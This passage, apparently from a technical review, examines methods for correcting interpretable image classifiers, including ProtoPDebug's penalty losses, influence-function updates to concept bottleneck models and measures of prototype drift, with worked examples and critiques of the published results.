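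For = (2.4 + 0.7) / 2 = 1.55

In ProtoPNet's similarity formula, these values correspond to squared distances of about 0.1 and 1. With the weight of 100 that Bontempelli and colleagues used for birds, the penalty adds 155 to the total loss. Moving the closer prototype to a squared distance of 1 lowers its similarity to 0.7 and the total loss by 85. Guessing evenly among 20 species gives a cross-entropy of only 3.0, so the penalty initially dominates training.

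Because of the maximum, each step pushes away only the closest prototype in each class. If two prototypes match the same branch, the second starts to move once the first is farther from the branch than the second is.

The forgetting loss resembles the separation loss, which pushes prototypes away from patches of other classes. But a confound appears in images of the prototype's own class, where the clustering loss pulls prototypes closer to patches. The clustering loss only requires each image to have some patch close to a prototype of its class, and a square stamped on every photograph easily meets that requirement. The forgetting loss has to outweigh this effect, which is one reason for its large weight. The clustering loss had a weight of 0.5 and the separation loss 0.08.

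The remembering loss, Rem, protects the valid patches:

Rem = −(1/v) · Σ over classes of min similarity(prototype, valid patch)

Minimising the remembering loss raises the lowest similarity between the class's prototypes and its valid patches. Suppose a class has a head prototype and a wing prototype, and the user marks both a head and a wing as valid. If the formula is taken literally, the lowest similarity is then between the head prototype and the wing patch, or between the wing prototype and the head patch, so the loss pulls each prototype towards the other's body part. Counting only the best-matching prototype for each valid patch would avoid this. The bird experiments were not affected, because the researchers switched off the remembering loss for them.

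### Why a penalty cannot guarantee removal

Bontempelli and colleagues first formulated the task as finding the parameters closest to the old ones, under the hard constraint that the prototypes activate little or not at all on the forbidden patches. This constraint complicates gradient descent, so they replaced it with the forgetting loss. The final loss has no term for the distance from the old parameters, so the network stays near its old state mainly because training starts there.

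Unlike a constraint, a penalty does not rule out matching the confound. If the match lowers the classification loss by more than it raises the penalty, the optimiser will keep some of it. The penalty's push also weakens quickly as a prototype moves away from the forbidden patch. For squared distance d², the similarity changes at a rate of roughly 1 / (d²(d² + 1)), which is 9.1 at a squared distance of 0.1 and 0.5 at 1. The push is therefore 18 times weaker at the greater distance, although the prototype still has a similarity of 0.7 to the patch.

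The penalty also applies only to the patches in the set. A prototype can move away from one stored branch and still match branches that look different, so the set may need many examples of natural backgrounds. Donnelly and colleagues point out that ProtoPDebug, unlike Proto-RSet, does not guarantee that even the prototypes a user has rejected will be removed.

Although the method allows every weight to change, Bontempelli and colleagues froze the pretrained layers of the feature extractor so that training would mainly update the prototypes. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the method can repair faults in the features.

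They also switched off projection, because it tended to move prototypes closer to the confounds and would have disadvantaged the uncorrected ProtoPNet. The pictures users see are therefore only a prototype's closest matches. An owner who needs exact pictures could project once at the end and leave forbidden patches out of the search, but the researchers did not test this.

### Rejected patches compared with pixel masks

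A penalty can also apply to pixels instead of stored patches. In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) trained a prototype network to classify the margins of breast lesions in mammograms. An ordinary ProtoPNet had high validation accuracy but based its predictions on medically irrelevant regions. A radiologist therefore marked the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and training penalised activation elsewhere.

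With m = 1 for relevant pixels and m = 0 for the rest, and A for a prototype's heat map, the penalty for one annotated image is

Σ over prototypes of the image's class of ‖(1 − m) · A‖ + Σ over all other prototypes of ‖A‖

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. The penalty counts only activation outside the mask for prototypes of the image's own class, and all activation for prototypes of other classes. For images without detailed marks, Barnett and colleagues used the rectangle around the lesion as a coarse mask. They applied the penalty during full training, which took 50 hours on one graphics card, so IAIA-BL was not designed as a quick repair.

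To compare masks with rejected patches, Bontempelli and colleagues used 150 training photographs of five bird species. For three of the species, they placed a coloured square at a random position in every training photograph, using a different colour for each species. They added no squares to the test photographs. Every network had two prototypes per species.

ProtoPDebug received three corrections, one example of each square. IAIA-BL received masks for either three photographs or 5%, 20% or 100% of the training set. After 15 epochs, all the networks classified the training photographs almost perfectly, so training performance did not reveal the fault.

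On the test photographs, ProtoPDebug with its three corrections performed as well as a network trained on photographs without squares. IAIA-BL did not improve at all with three masks. It improved with more, but did not match that network even with a mask for every photograph.

This is strong evidence that rejecting patches takes less work when the confound always looks the same. A coloured square is the ideal case because one example describes it almost completely, whereas a shoreline varies between photographs. IAIA-BL's settings do not seem to have put it at a disadvantage in the comparison. The researchers chose its penalty weight from four values by performance on the test set, which if anything helped it.

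However, all the methods received their feedback from the start of training, so the test shows how well a penalty keeps a network from learning a confound. This may be easier than removing one that the network has already learned. ProtoPDebug also sometimes learned to match water, which was not among the forbidden patches.

### Natural backgrounds

In the second bird test, Bontempelli and colleagues ran the full loop, with lay people judging the patches. They trained a ProtoPNet on the 20 species for which the background mattered most and corrected the worst five. They measured classification with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images assigned to a species that show it) and recall (the share of the species' images that the model finds). The table gives activation precision separately for the two prototypes of each species.

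| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Activation precision before (%) | Activation precision after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 75 and 75 | 84 and 84 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 73 and 48 | 94 and 95 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 27 and 93 | 89 and 89 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 79 and 79 | 95 and 95 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 85 and 86 | 89 and 89 |
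| Average | 0.56 | 0.69 | 72 | 90 |

The paper gives the average activation precision before the update as 68%, but that average covers only the first prototype of each species. The average over both prototypes is 72%, so the gain is 18 points rather than 22.

The results for single species are less certain than the averages. In the first version of the paper, from 2022, Bontempelli and colleagues started from the same scores and reached an average F1 of only 0.62, with an activation precision of 88%. (They reported the gain in F1 as 0.08, but their table implies 0.06.) The flycatcher's F1 rose from 0.38 to 0.40 in that version and to 0.64 in the later one. Activation precision differs much less between the two versions, so the evidence that the prototypes moved onto the birds is stronger than the evidence for any particular gain in classification.

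The choice of species probably makes the gains look larger than usual, since the model relies less on the background for an average species and a correction would help less.

After the update, the two prototypes of each species have almost identical activation precision, possibly because they have become near-duplicates that match the same region. Nothing in the loss prevents this, and Bontempelli and colleagues acknowledge that ProtoPNet's training does not encourage distinct prototypes. Equal scores don't prove duplication, and three of the five pairs were already nearly equal before the update. Still, an owner should compare the pictures before treating two prototypes as separate evidence.

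Each run took between 5 and 30 minutes on a machine with two graphics cards, for networks with at most 20 species and two prototypes per species. With 200 species, Donnelly and colleagues needed about an hour and a half.

### Chest x-rays

Bontempelli and colleagues also applied ProtoPDebug to a network that detects COVID-19 in chest x-rays. Its training images came from different collections, and only 250 of the 7,640 were positive. The researchers tested the network on images from two other collections, where the confounds in the training images no longer reliably predicted the diagnosis.

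They raised the weight of the forgetting loss to 200. In the last round, they cut the clustering and separation losses to a quarter of their usual weight and gave the remembering loss a weight of 0.01. The F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over four rounds. It had already reached 0.55 in the third, so the last round improved the prototypes without improving classification.

Without the remembering loss, F1 was 0.44 instead of 0.55 in the third round and 0.40 instead of 0.54 in the fourth. Bontempelli and colleagues expected the loss to help when confounds are widespread, because the network otherwise has trouble finding and keeping good prototypes.

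The update doubled the F1 score, but the classifier is still weak. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images. If the score is the average over the two classes, as in the coloured-square test, a model that labels every x-ray positive gets 0.26, the same as the original network. This fits the researchers' finding that the original network predicted COVID-19 too often. Tossing a coin for each image would give about 0.49, so the original network was useless as a classifier. A specialist's verdicts on the lungs might have improved the updated network further.

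### Relapse and new confounds

An update can fail over time in two ways. The network can relapse to a confound that the user had removed, or it can learn a different one that was already in the photographs but that it had not needed before.

The forgetting loss addresses relapse, because forbidden patches stay in the set for every later round. But if someone later trains the network on new photographs with the ordinary loss, which doesn't use the set, the prototypes can return to the old confounds.

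New confounds are harder to prevent because the penalty covers only what a user has already seen and rejected. In the first version of the bird test, Bontempelli and colleagues corrected a prototype that matched tree branches, but in the next round the network learned to match a chain for the same species. Both appear with that species in the training photographs, so once matching branches was penalized, matching the chain was the next easiest way to lower the classification loss.

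The user therefore has to inspect the network again after every update. In the conference version, the share of background patches fell with each round. At least 80% of participants agreed that 19 of the 97 patches they judged in the first round showed background, compared with 6 of 74 in the second and 3 of 78 in the third. Each session took 9 to 15 minutes.

The loop ended even though three background patches remained, because the rule for accepting a prototype used only the image that activated it most. A prototype could pass by matching a bird in that image and still match the sea in the image that activated it third or fourth most. An owner can prevent this by applying the rule to all the images shown.

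### Interactive prototype revision

Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022), in *But that's not why*, measured the same process on a full-size ProtoPNet, with 200 species and 2,000 prototypes. In their method, each rejected prototype becomes an antitype, a fixed point in the feature space that repels all prototypes. The penalty is

max over all pairs of log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) / (−log ε)

where d² is the squared distance between a prototype and an antitype. This is ProtoPNet's similarity, scaled so that an exact match costs 1. With ε = 0.0001, a similarity of 2.40 costs 0.26. Unlike the forgetting loss, the formula takes a single maximum over the whole network, so each step pushes away only the one prototype that is closest to an antitype.

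A second term is meant to keep the prototypes within the range of real features, where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. As printed, it counts the coordinates outside that range. A count doesn't change when a coordinate moves slightly, so gradient descent can't use it to move the prototypes back into range. The researchers' code may use a smoother version.

Training with these terms moves the prototypes while the feature extractor stays fixed. This saves computation and keeps the antitypes valid, since a stored vector would no longer represent the rejected patch if the features changed. The researchers then refit the classifier layer. Unlike ProtoPDebug, their method projects the prototypes at the start of every round, so users always judge real patches.

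Gerstenberger and colleagues used the dataset's bird outlines in place of a user's judgments, rejecting every prototype whose patch did not overlap the bird. Between 157 and 251 prototypes failed this test in the original networks. After one round of training, between 38 and 77 failed. The penalty had kept prototypes away from the rejected patches, so these failures all showed new patches of background, though some may have looked much like the old ones. After five rounds, the number of prototypes off the bird approached zero.

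The researchers compared this revision with masking, which removes the same prototypes from the classifier layer and refits the rest.

| Update | Accuracy before refitting (%) | Accuracy after refitting (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | – | 77.8 |
| Masking | 77.0 | 77.6 |
| Revision, one round | 73.2 | 74.5 |
| Revision, all rounds | 73.9 | 74.9 |

Revision lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, while masking barely lowered it. But revision also improved many prototypes that masking does not change. The number of prototypes with at least 75% of their patch on the bird rose from 1,077 to 1,583. The other 417 had less overlap because the simulated user accepted any prototype that touched the bird.

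Masking works well here because most species still have plenty of good prototypes. Each species had ten, and only about a tenth of the 2,000 prototypes missed the bird. Bontempelli and colleagues advise against masking because, with two prototypes per species and a square on every photograph, a species may have no good ones. The owner can therefore start by counting the good prototypes in each affected class. If several remain, removing the bad ones takes less computation and loses less accuracy. If none remain, the network has to learn new ones, and a penalty helps keep them from relying on the old confound.

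Gerstenberger and colleagues estimate that the user needs about 350 clicks. This appears to count only rejections, since the first round alone has about 206. The user would also have to look at all 2,000 prototypes in each of five rounds, which would take almost 17 hours at the pace of ProtoPDebug's lay judges. Gerstenberger and colleagues suggest showing only some of the prototypes in each round.

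### Penalties with a threshold

YoursProtoP, the 2025 method for splitting mixed prototypes, also penalizes unwanted matches, and three of its developers had worked on ProtoPDebug. YoursProtoP's penalty stops once the unwanted activation is low enough, but ProtoPDebug's forgetting loss never reaches zero. ProtoPDebug therefore keeps slightly adjusting prototypes that already ignore the forbidden patch.

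A threshold is easier to choose in YoursProtoP because activations in PIP-Net always lie between 0 and 1. ProtoPNet's similarity scores can reach 18.4 with the ε of 10⁻⁸ that Bontempelli and colleagues used in the forgetting loss, so the owner would have to find out which values still affect predictions.

YoursProtoP also uses the user's feedback to decide when to stop training. Michalski and colleagues stop when the two new prototypes handle 99.9% of the labelled patches correctly or when the loss stays below 0.02. The same idea would suit ProtoPDebug, where users rely on the next inspection to see whether a rejected patch still activates a prototype. After each round, the software could calculate how similar the rejected patches are to the prototypes and warn the user about any similarities that remain high. A person would still need to notice new confounds, such as the chain.

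## Updating a concept bottleneck model from corrected data

Errors in a concept bottleneck model often come from its training data. An expert may find that a few hundred photographs are labelled with the wrong wing colour, or decide that a concept should never have been on the list. Correcting the data can be quick, but the trained model still reflects the old data. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for estimating the weights that full retraining on the corrected data would produce. In January 2026, Lin and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, extended the method so that it can also add new images. Both versions use influence functions, formulas that estimate how a model's weights would change if some of its training data changed.

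### Estimating the effect of one label

One example is a predictor that outputs its single parameter θ for every image. Its training data has ten labels, six of them 1 and four of them 0. Training minimises the sum of ½(θ − y)² over the labels y, so the best θ is their mean, 0.6.

The gradient for one label is θ − y. At θ = 0.6 it is −0.4 for a label of 1 and 0.6 for a label of 0, and the ten gradients add up to zero because θ is at the minimum. The Hessian, or curvature, is the rate at which this total changes with θ. Here it is 10, because each of the ten labels contributes 1.

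Suppose one of the zeros should have been a 1. Correcting it changes the total gradient by −0.4 − 0.6 = −1, and θ has to move until the total is zero again:

new θ = 0.6 − (−1)/10 = 0.7

Retraining gives 7/10, so the estimate is exact. Removing a label of 1 instead takes a gradient of −0.4 out of the total:

new θ = 0.6 + (−0.4)/10 = 0.56

Retraining on the remaining nine labels gives 5/9, or 0.556. The estimate is slightly off because it still divides by the old curvature of 10. The error grows faster than the number of labels removed. Removing three labels of 1 gives an estimate of 0.48, while retraining gives 0.429, so the error is about twelve times as large as when one label is removed.

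Concept predictors normally minimise cross-entropy, whose curvature changes with the prediction, so the estimate is inexact even for a corrected label. If the ten labels train a single raw score that a sigmoid function turns into a probability, the estimated probability after correcting one label is 0.695, while the exact value is 0.7. After correcting three, the estimate is 0.84 and the exact value is 0.9.

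For a model with many weights, the same step reads

new weights ≈ old weights − H⁻¹ · Σ (gradient with the corrected label − gradient with the wrong label)

The sum covers only the corrected labels. H is the Hessian of the loss on the whole training set, and multiplying by its inverse replaces the division by 10.

### Why the update has two stages

Hu and colleagues first apply this formula to the concept predictor g, then update the label predictor f, which learned from the old concept values. Changing g alters those values for every training image, including images whose labels were correct, so the formula for f sums over all training images and compares the gradients of f's loss under the old and new values.

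Suppose g gives "black wing" a value of 0.6 for a species, f multiplies it by a weight of 3, and the resulting score of 1.8 fits the training data. A correction raises the concept value to 0.7, so the old weight now gives a score of 2.1. If f minimises half the squared error, the gradient of that error is now (2.1 − 1.8) × 0.7 = 0.21, and its curvature before the correction was 0.6² = 0.36. The second stage lowers the weight by 0.21/0.36, from 3 to 2.42, which gives a score of 1.69. Retraining f would give a weight of 2.57 and restore the score of 1.8. The second stage removes most of the mismatch but overshoots because it uses the curvature from before the correction.

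An owner can avoid this second approximation by retraining f directly. Lin and colleagues note in their appendix that f is a single linear layer that takes little compute to retrain, and that retraining it is "more practical and accurate". The best procedure may therefore be to estimate the new g and refit f on its output. Their main experiments use the formula for both parts, so they don't show how much accuracy refitting f would add.

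The derivation also assumes that g minimises the concept loss alone, as it does after independent or sequential training. Joint training fits g partly to the class labels, so the concept gradients no longer sum to zero at the starting point and the formula would need an extra term.

### Removing a concept

Deleting a concept removes a row of weights from the last layer of g and one weight per class from f. An influence function can only estimate how existing weights change, so it can't compare a model with 112 concepts to one with 102.

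Hu and colleagues solve this by padding with zeros. They keep the removed concept's row in g but require all its weights to be zero, so the concept's value is zero for every image. Because f is linear, the concept then adds nothing to any class score. For example, with concept values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 and weights of 2, −1 and 1, setting the second value to zero gives 1.8 + 0 + 0.7 = 2.5, the same score as a model with only the other two concepts. After updating both parts, the software deletes the zero row from g and the matching weights from f.

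This works if f receives the raw scores of g. If a sigmoid were applied between them, a raw score of zero would become 0.5 and still count towards the classes.

The other rows of g change too, because all concepts share the earlier layers of the network. Those layers were also trained to predict the removed concept, and retraining without it would let them fit the remaining concepts more closely. The update is therefore more thorough than the edits to post-hoc concept models, which only set a concept's weight to zero for one class.

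Both papers state that the method extends directly to adding concepts, but neither tests this. A new concept has no trained weights, so there is no earlier minimum near which the approximation would hold.

### Removing and adding images

Sometimes a whole image must be removed, because someone has tampered with it or because the person it shows withdraws consent. For g, the update adds H⁻¹ times the gradients of the removed images, as in the step from 0.6 to 0.56. For f, the training set is smaller and the concept values of the remaining images have also changed. The method first estimates f for the smaller training set with the old concept values, then corrects the result for the new ones.

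In the 2024 paper, the formula for the first of these steps sums the gradients of the remaining images instead of the removed ones. The two sums are equal and opposite, so the update goes in the wrong direction. In the example with ten labels, removing a 1 would raise θ to 0.64. Lin and colleagues' main text has the right formula, but an algorithm in their appendix repeats the wrong one, so the signs are worth checking when implementing this method.

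Adding images works the same way with the opposite sign. When a doctor keeps correcting the same concept at test time, the model's owner can add the corrected images to the training data and update the model, so that the interventions have a lasting effect. This is one answer to Koh and colleagues' question of how a model might learn from interventions. The added images can no longer be used as test images.

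### Making the curvature manageable

Lin and colleagues describe the concept predictor as a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network with around 11 million weights. Its full Hessian would have about 120 trillion entries and take up almost 500 terabytes. The Hessian may also be unusable because the loss of a deep network is not convex. The curvature may be negative in some directions, and the formula would move the weights the wrong way along them.

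The researchers therefore use an approximation with the unwieldy name of eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or EK-FAC. It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which measures curvature by how large the gradients of the individual training examples are in each direction. This matrix never has negative curvature. EK-FAC then makes it small enough to invert:

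- It treats the layers of the network as independent, so each layer has a separate matrix.
- It builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, which describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 112 outputs, this reduces 3.3 billion entries to about 275,000.
- It finds the main directions of these two matrices and measures the curvature along each direction again from the actual gradients. This is the eigenvalue correction.

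Finally, the method adds a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Without damping, a gradient of 0.01 in a direction with a curvature of 0.0001 would produce a step of 100. Damping of 0.01 cuts that step to about 1. Damping also shortens steps that were already the right size. In the first example, with damping of 1, θ would move from 0.6 to 0.691 instead of 0.7.

The EK-FAC approximation improved the results as well as the speed. Applying the formulas directly took Hu and colleagues about twice as long. On knee x-rays, Lin and colleagues' direct version scored 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points below full retraining for corrections and removals, and EK-FAC nearly closed that gap. Hu and colleagues suggest that the direct version does worse because its Hessians are almost impossible to invert accurately.

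### Results against full retraining

Lin and colleagues tested the updates on knee x-rays, bird photographs, celebrity faces and 1,011 skin images for diagnosing melanoma. To correct labels, they changed one randomly chosen concept label in 3% of the images. To remove concepts, they deleted one of the ten x-ray concepts or ten of the 112 bird concepts. They also removed 3% of the training images. In a separate test, they trained on 90% of the images and then added the other 10%. The table compares the F1 scores of the retrained and updated models on three of the datasets.

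| Edit | Knee x-rays, retrained | Knee x-rays, updated | Birds, retrained | Birds, updated | Skin images, retrained | Skin images, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct concept labels | 0.883 | 0.881 | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.783 | 0.781 |
| Remove concepts | 0.845 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.761 |
| Remove images | 0.881 | 0.880 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.773 |
| Add images | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.785 | 0.783 |

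The largest loss, 0.9 percentage points, came from removing concepts from the skin model. Most differences were no larger than the spread between repeated runs. On the face data, the updated models also came close to the retrained ones, but all of them scored only about 0.38.

The time saved is much larger. Correcting labels in the x-ray model took about 2.4 minutes, compared with 298 minutes for retraining. For the birds, Hu and colleagues (ICML 2025) report 0.65 minutes instead of 86. Both teams used a single consumer graphics card. Neither tried the most natural alternative, a few epochs of ordinary training from the current weights, which might also take only minutes.

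For corrected bird labels, Lin and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.796 for the updated model in their text but 0.792 in their results table. The higher figure comes from the earlier paper. The retrained model scores 0.797 in both papers, so the gap between updating and retraining grew from 0.1 points in the earlier paper to 0.5 in Lin and colleagues' table. Differences of a few tenths of a point in these tables are weak evidence that one method is better.

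A more serious weakness of the main comparison is that neither paper gives the model's score before the update. Changing one label in 3% of the bird images changes only about 0.03% of all the concept labels. Full retraining on such similar data would give a very similar model, so the original model might well score 0.797 too. The direct version shows that a bad update can lower the score by several points, so the comparison is still good evidence that the EK-FAC update does little harm. It only weakly supports the claim that the update makes the correction.

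A test with more noise comes closer to measuring this. The researchers corrupted 10% of the bird data, trained a model on it, and then either retrained on clean data or updated the faulty model. When the noise was in the class labels, using the fast update to remove the affected images raised accuracy from about 77.3% to 79.6% and F1 from about 0.769 to 0.782. When the noise was in the concept labels, the updated model's F1 score was within 0.003 of the retrained model's. The update was clearly useful here, but the researchers knew which data they had corrupted. An owner would have to find the errors first.

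Lin and colleagues also claim that the update keeps over 99% of the gain from cleaning the data, but their reported gaps don't support that level of precision. The gain is about 0.013 in F1, so losing 1% of it would mean a gap of roughly 0.0001. The claim makes more sense as a comparison of the final scores.

The random errors in these tests may also be easier to correct than real ones. All photographs of a bird species share the same concept labels, so correcting a species' wing colour changes about 30 training labels, and these changes all shift the weights in the same direction. The example with ten labels suggests that such an edit is harder to approximate than a few scattered ones, although neither paper tests this.

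### Larger batches and repeated edits

When Lin and colleagues varied the share of edited concept labels or removed images from 1% to 10%, the updated bird model's F1 score stayed within 0.0025 of the retrained model's. The gap widened slightly as they removed more concepts, up to 20. This fits the theory, since the approximation should get worse the further the weights have to move.

They describe the update as more than three times faster than retraining for such batches, compared with over 100 times faster for the x-ray corrections. The source of the smaller figure is unclear. Hu and colleagues cite their main results table for it, but the times in that table imply a factor of over 100, and neither paper lists times for the batches. The method doesn't explain a large slowdown either, because most of the computation goes into the curvature and each additional correction only adds another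 gradient. An owner planning a large edit should time a trial run.

Models in use need more than one update, and the errors can build up. Each estimate assumes that the current weights are at a minimum, but after the first approximate update they are only near one. In the example with ten labels, removing one label of 1 gives an estimate of 0.56. Removing a second, with the curvature reduced to 9, gives 0.511, while retraining gives 0.5. The error grows from 0.004 to 0.011. Removing both labels at once gives 0.52, which is a larger error because the curvature isn't updated between removals.

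To test this on the bird dataset, the researchers started from a model trained with 10% noise and cleaned up 1% at a time over ten updates, each building on the previous result. For removed images, the final accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of retraining. Removing concepts produced a visible gap from the start, but it did not widen over the ten updates.

This is encouraging for routine maintenance, although ten small edits are few for a model that stays in use for years. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that very large changes may still require occasional full retraining. A safeguard that needs less computation would be to compute the total gradient over the whole current training set before an update. If it is far from zero, the weights have drifted from the minimum, and including it in the next step corrects part of the drift. In the example, this would change the second estimate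 from 0.511 to 0.507.

### Do removed images leave a trace?

Removing an image from the training data can be a legal duty, for example when someone invokes the right to be forgotten under European data protection law. The model should then behave as if it had never been trained on the image. Researchers call this unlearning and often test it with a membership inference attack, which uses a model's output to infer whether an image was in its training data. Such attacks can work because models tend to be more confident about images they were trained on.

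Hu and colleagues ran such an attack on 200 training photographs and 200 test photographs of birds. The attack scores each photograph, and a higher score means that the photograph looks more like training data. The average score was 0.0635 for the training photographs and 0.0495 for the test photographs. After the update removed the 200 training photographs, their average fell to 0.0521.

The gap therefore shrank from 0.0140 to 0.0026, about 19% of its original size. Lin and colleagues describe the removed photographs as successfully unlearned and the requirement as satisfied, but the result supports the more modest claim that the update removes most of the average trace.

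Two pieces of evidence are missing. The first is the score that the 200 photographs would get from a model retrained without them. Even that model could show a small gap because of random differences between the two groups of photographs. The second is the result for each photograph. An average close to the baseline can hide a few photographs that an attacker would still recognise with confidence, leaving the people in them unprotected.

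The method also does not formally guarantee that the removed data can't be recognized from the updated model. Some approximate unlearning methods add random noise to the weights to mask what remains of that data, but neither paper describes such a step. Full retraining is safer when the law or a contract requires complete removal.

### How reliable the estimates are in deep networks

Influence functions come from statistics, where models are often convex and small. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports tests of them on networks ranging from small ones to ResNet-50. The estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks, often wrong in very deep and wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy also depended on the strength of the penalty on large weights, the method of approximating curvature, and the choice of test images.

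Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, returned to these experiments because the reason for the failures was unclear. They first confirmed that influence functions work where the loss is convex, then examined the procedures used to validate them. Checking an estimate by retraining can make a correct estimate look wrong, because two training runs of a deep network on the same data can end at different weights, and the difference may be larger than the effect of one image.

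A ResNet-18 lies between the networks where the estimates worked and those where they often failed. The good F1 scores aren't enough to tell whether the estimates work for it, because an average over thousands of test images can stay the same while many individual predictions change.

In reply, Hu et al. and Lin et al. prove upper bounds on the distance between the estimated and retrained weights of g, and conclude that the error is tolerable with enough damping. The proof assumes that the concept loss is convex in the weights of g. Deep networks violate this assumption, so the bounds don't cover the cases where the earlier tests found failures.

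They are also too loose to be useful. To get from the estimate to the retrained weights, the proof needs the difference between two inverse curvatures, one before and one after the removal, but Lin and colleagues' version adds them. For the removal of one label of 1 in the first example, the printed formula gives a limit of

(1/9 + 1/10) × 0.4 = 0.084

The actual error of the estimate is 0.004, which is what the formula gives with a minus sign. Leaving θ at 0.6 would give an error of only 0.044, so the printed limit can't show that an updated model is closer to the retrained model than the original is.

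More damping lowers the limit, but in the proof it also penalizes large weights in the retrained model. A strong penalty brings the updated and retrained models closer partly by keeping the weights of both near zero, and both may then predict concepts poorly. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments, and the owner of a deeper network should compare at least one update with full retraining before relying on the method.

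### Task scores and the quality of the concepts

Nearly all of these results measure task performance. Neither paper reports concept accuracy before and after an update, or whether the predictor identifies a corrected concept correctly on new images. The membership scores concern privacy. No experiment measures leakage, the hidden class information that predicted concepts can carry.

This gap is a particular problem for a two-stage update, because the second stage can hide a failure of the first. In the earlier example, updating f restored most of the class score by changing the weight for "black wing", and it would have done so whether 0.7 was a better or worse concept value. An update could therefore leave the predicted wing colour wrong and still match the F1 score of retraining.

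In an experiment that bears more directly on the explanations, the researchers ranked the bird concepts by how much the model's performance dropped when they removed each one, first by retraining and then by the fast update. The two rankings shared nine of their top ten concepts. Removing the ten concepts with the highest influence-function scores lowered F1 by more than 0.025, while removing the ten with the lowest scores changed it by less than 0.005. The estimate is thus a good guide to which concepts the model depends on, and an owner could use it to decide which to inspect first. It does not show that those concepts are correct, since a model may depend heavily on a concept it has learned from the background.

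The missing check is fairly simple. The owner keeps some of the expert's corrected images out of training. After the update, the owner compares the old and new values of g for the corrected concept on those images, and for the other concepts on a sample of ordinary images. This takes one forward pass per image through each version of the model. If the class score has barely changed but the corrected concept is still wrong, f has adapted to the error and the explanation needs further work.

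## Adapting the feature extractor while keeping explanations stable

A model's owner may need to change the feature extractor because it confuses two things, such as a barred wing and striped bark, or because the model has to learn new species. But the change can alter what the existing explanations refer to, including correct ones.

### How a fixed prototype comes to match something else

Suppose the feature extractor describes each patch with two numbers, so each patch is a point on a plane. A prototype lies at (1, 0), which is 0° on a circle of radius 1. One photograph contains a wing patch at 10° and a branch patch at −20° on the same circle. Further training then rotates all the features by 10° but leaves the prototype where it was. The similarities come from ProtoPNet's formula with ε = 0.0001.

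| Patch | Angle before | Similarity before | Angle after | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 10° | 3.52 | 20° | 2.23 |
| Branch | −20° | 2.23 | −10° | 3.52 |

The prototype matched the wing before the feature extractor's update and matches the branch after it. The class score stays the same because the network keeps only the highest similarity, which is 3.52 both times, so an accuracy test would miss the fault. The heat map now highlights the branch, but the prototype's stored picture still shows a wing.

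The features are no worse than before, since a rotation preserves all distances between patches. Rotating the prototype by 10° as well would have prevented the fault. Real training distorts the features in more complicated ways, so no single correction will suit every prototype. Projection is also unreliable, since it may replace the picture of the wing with one of the branch.

Concept directions have the same weakness. Before the rotation, a direction along the first axis gives the wing a value of 0.985 and the branch a value of 0.940. After the rotation, the two values are swapped.

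### Measuring drift separately from accuracy

Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023), in *ICICLE*, call this problem interpretability concept drift. They define it, for a prototype and an image, as

average over all patches of |similarity before the update − similarity after it|

In the example, both similarities change by 1.29, so the drift is 1.29 even though the class score has not changed at all.

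Some drift is harmless to the explanation. If every similarity in a photograph falls by 0.5, the drift is 0.5, but the heat map still marks the same place. Rymarczyk and colleagues therefore also compare the regions a prototype highlights before and after an update. They divide the area both regions share by the area at least one covers. A score of 1 means the regions are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap.

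Consistency scores can't replace this comparison. A prototype that moves from the wing to the head in every photograph is perfectly consistent both before and after the update, although its meaning has changed. The owner has to keep a copy of the old model and run both versions on the same images to detect the move. After a repair, only the prototypes the owner wanted to keep should get a high overlap score, because the rejected ones are supposed to move.

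### Anchoring the features to fixed prototypes

In *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) keep the prototypes fixed and train the features to stay close to them. They start from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled photographs. With this network frozen, they group the patch vectors of each bird species into three or five clusters and use the cluster averages as prototypes. The clustering excludes background patches and keeps the clusters about equal in size, which helps spread the prototypes over different body parts.

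With five prototypes per species, this network classifies 77.96% of the bird test photographs correctly. To raise the accuracy, Zhu and colleagues add one transformer block to the end of the feature extractor. A transformer block calculates a correction and adds it to the vectors it receives. The new block is a copy of the one before it, except that the layers producing the correction start with weights of zero, so the network's output does not change at first.

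Training changes only the new block and the weights that set how much each prototype counts towards its class. The only label it needs for each photograph is the species. Because the new block comes last, training it takes less computation than training a block near the input.

Cross-entropy alone could still shift the features, as in the example with the wing and the branch. Zhu and colleagues therefore add a loss that ties each patch f to the prototype P of its cluster. It uses the share

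exp(f · P) / (sum of exp(f · Q) over all prototypes Q of the class)

Suppose a class has three prototypes, and a wing patch has dot products of 0.8 with the wing prototype and 0.3 and 0.1 with the others. The wing prototype's softmax share is then 48%. If the patch moves and the products become 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the share rises to 51%. The loss is meant to raise this share, but minimising the printed formula would lower it and push patches away from their own prototypes. Taking the negative logarithm of the share, as is usual for this type of loss, gives the effect described in the text.

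The results show why an owner should not judge such an update by accuracy alone. The table includes Huang and colleagues' consistency and stability scores, along with a distinctiveness score. To calculate distinctiveness, Zhu and colleagues draw a box around each prototype's strongest match and measure how much the boxes of one class overlap. A score of 100% means no overlap, so the measure can reveal duplicate prototypes that a consistency score misses.

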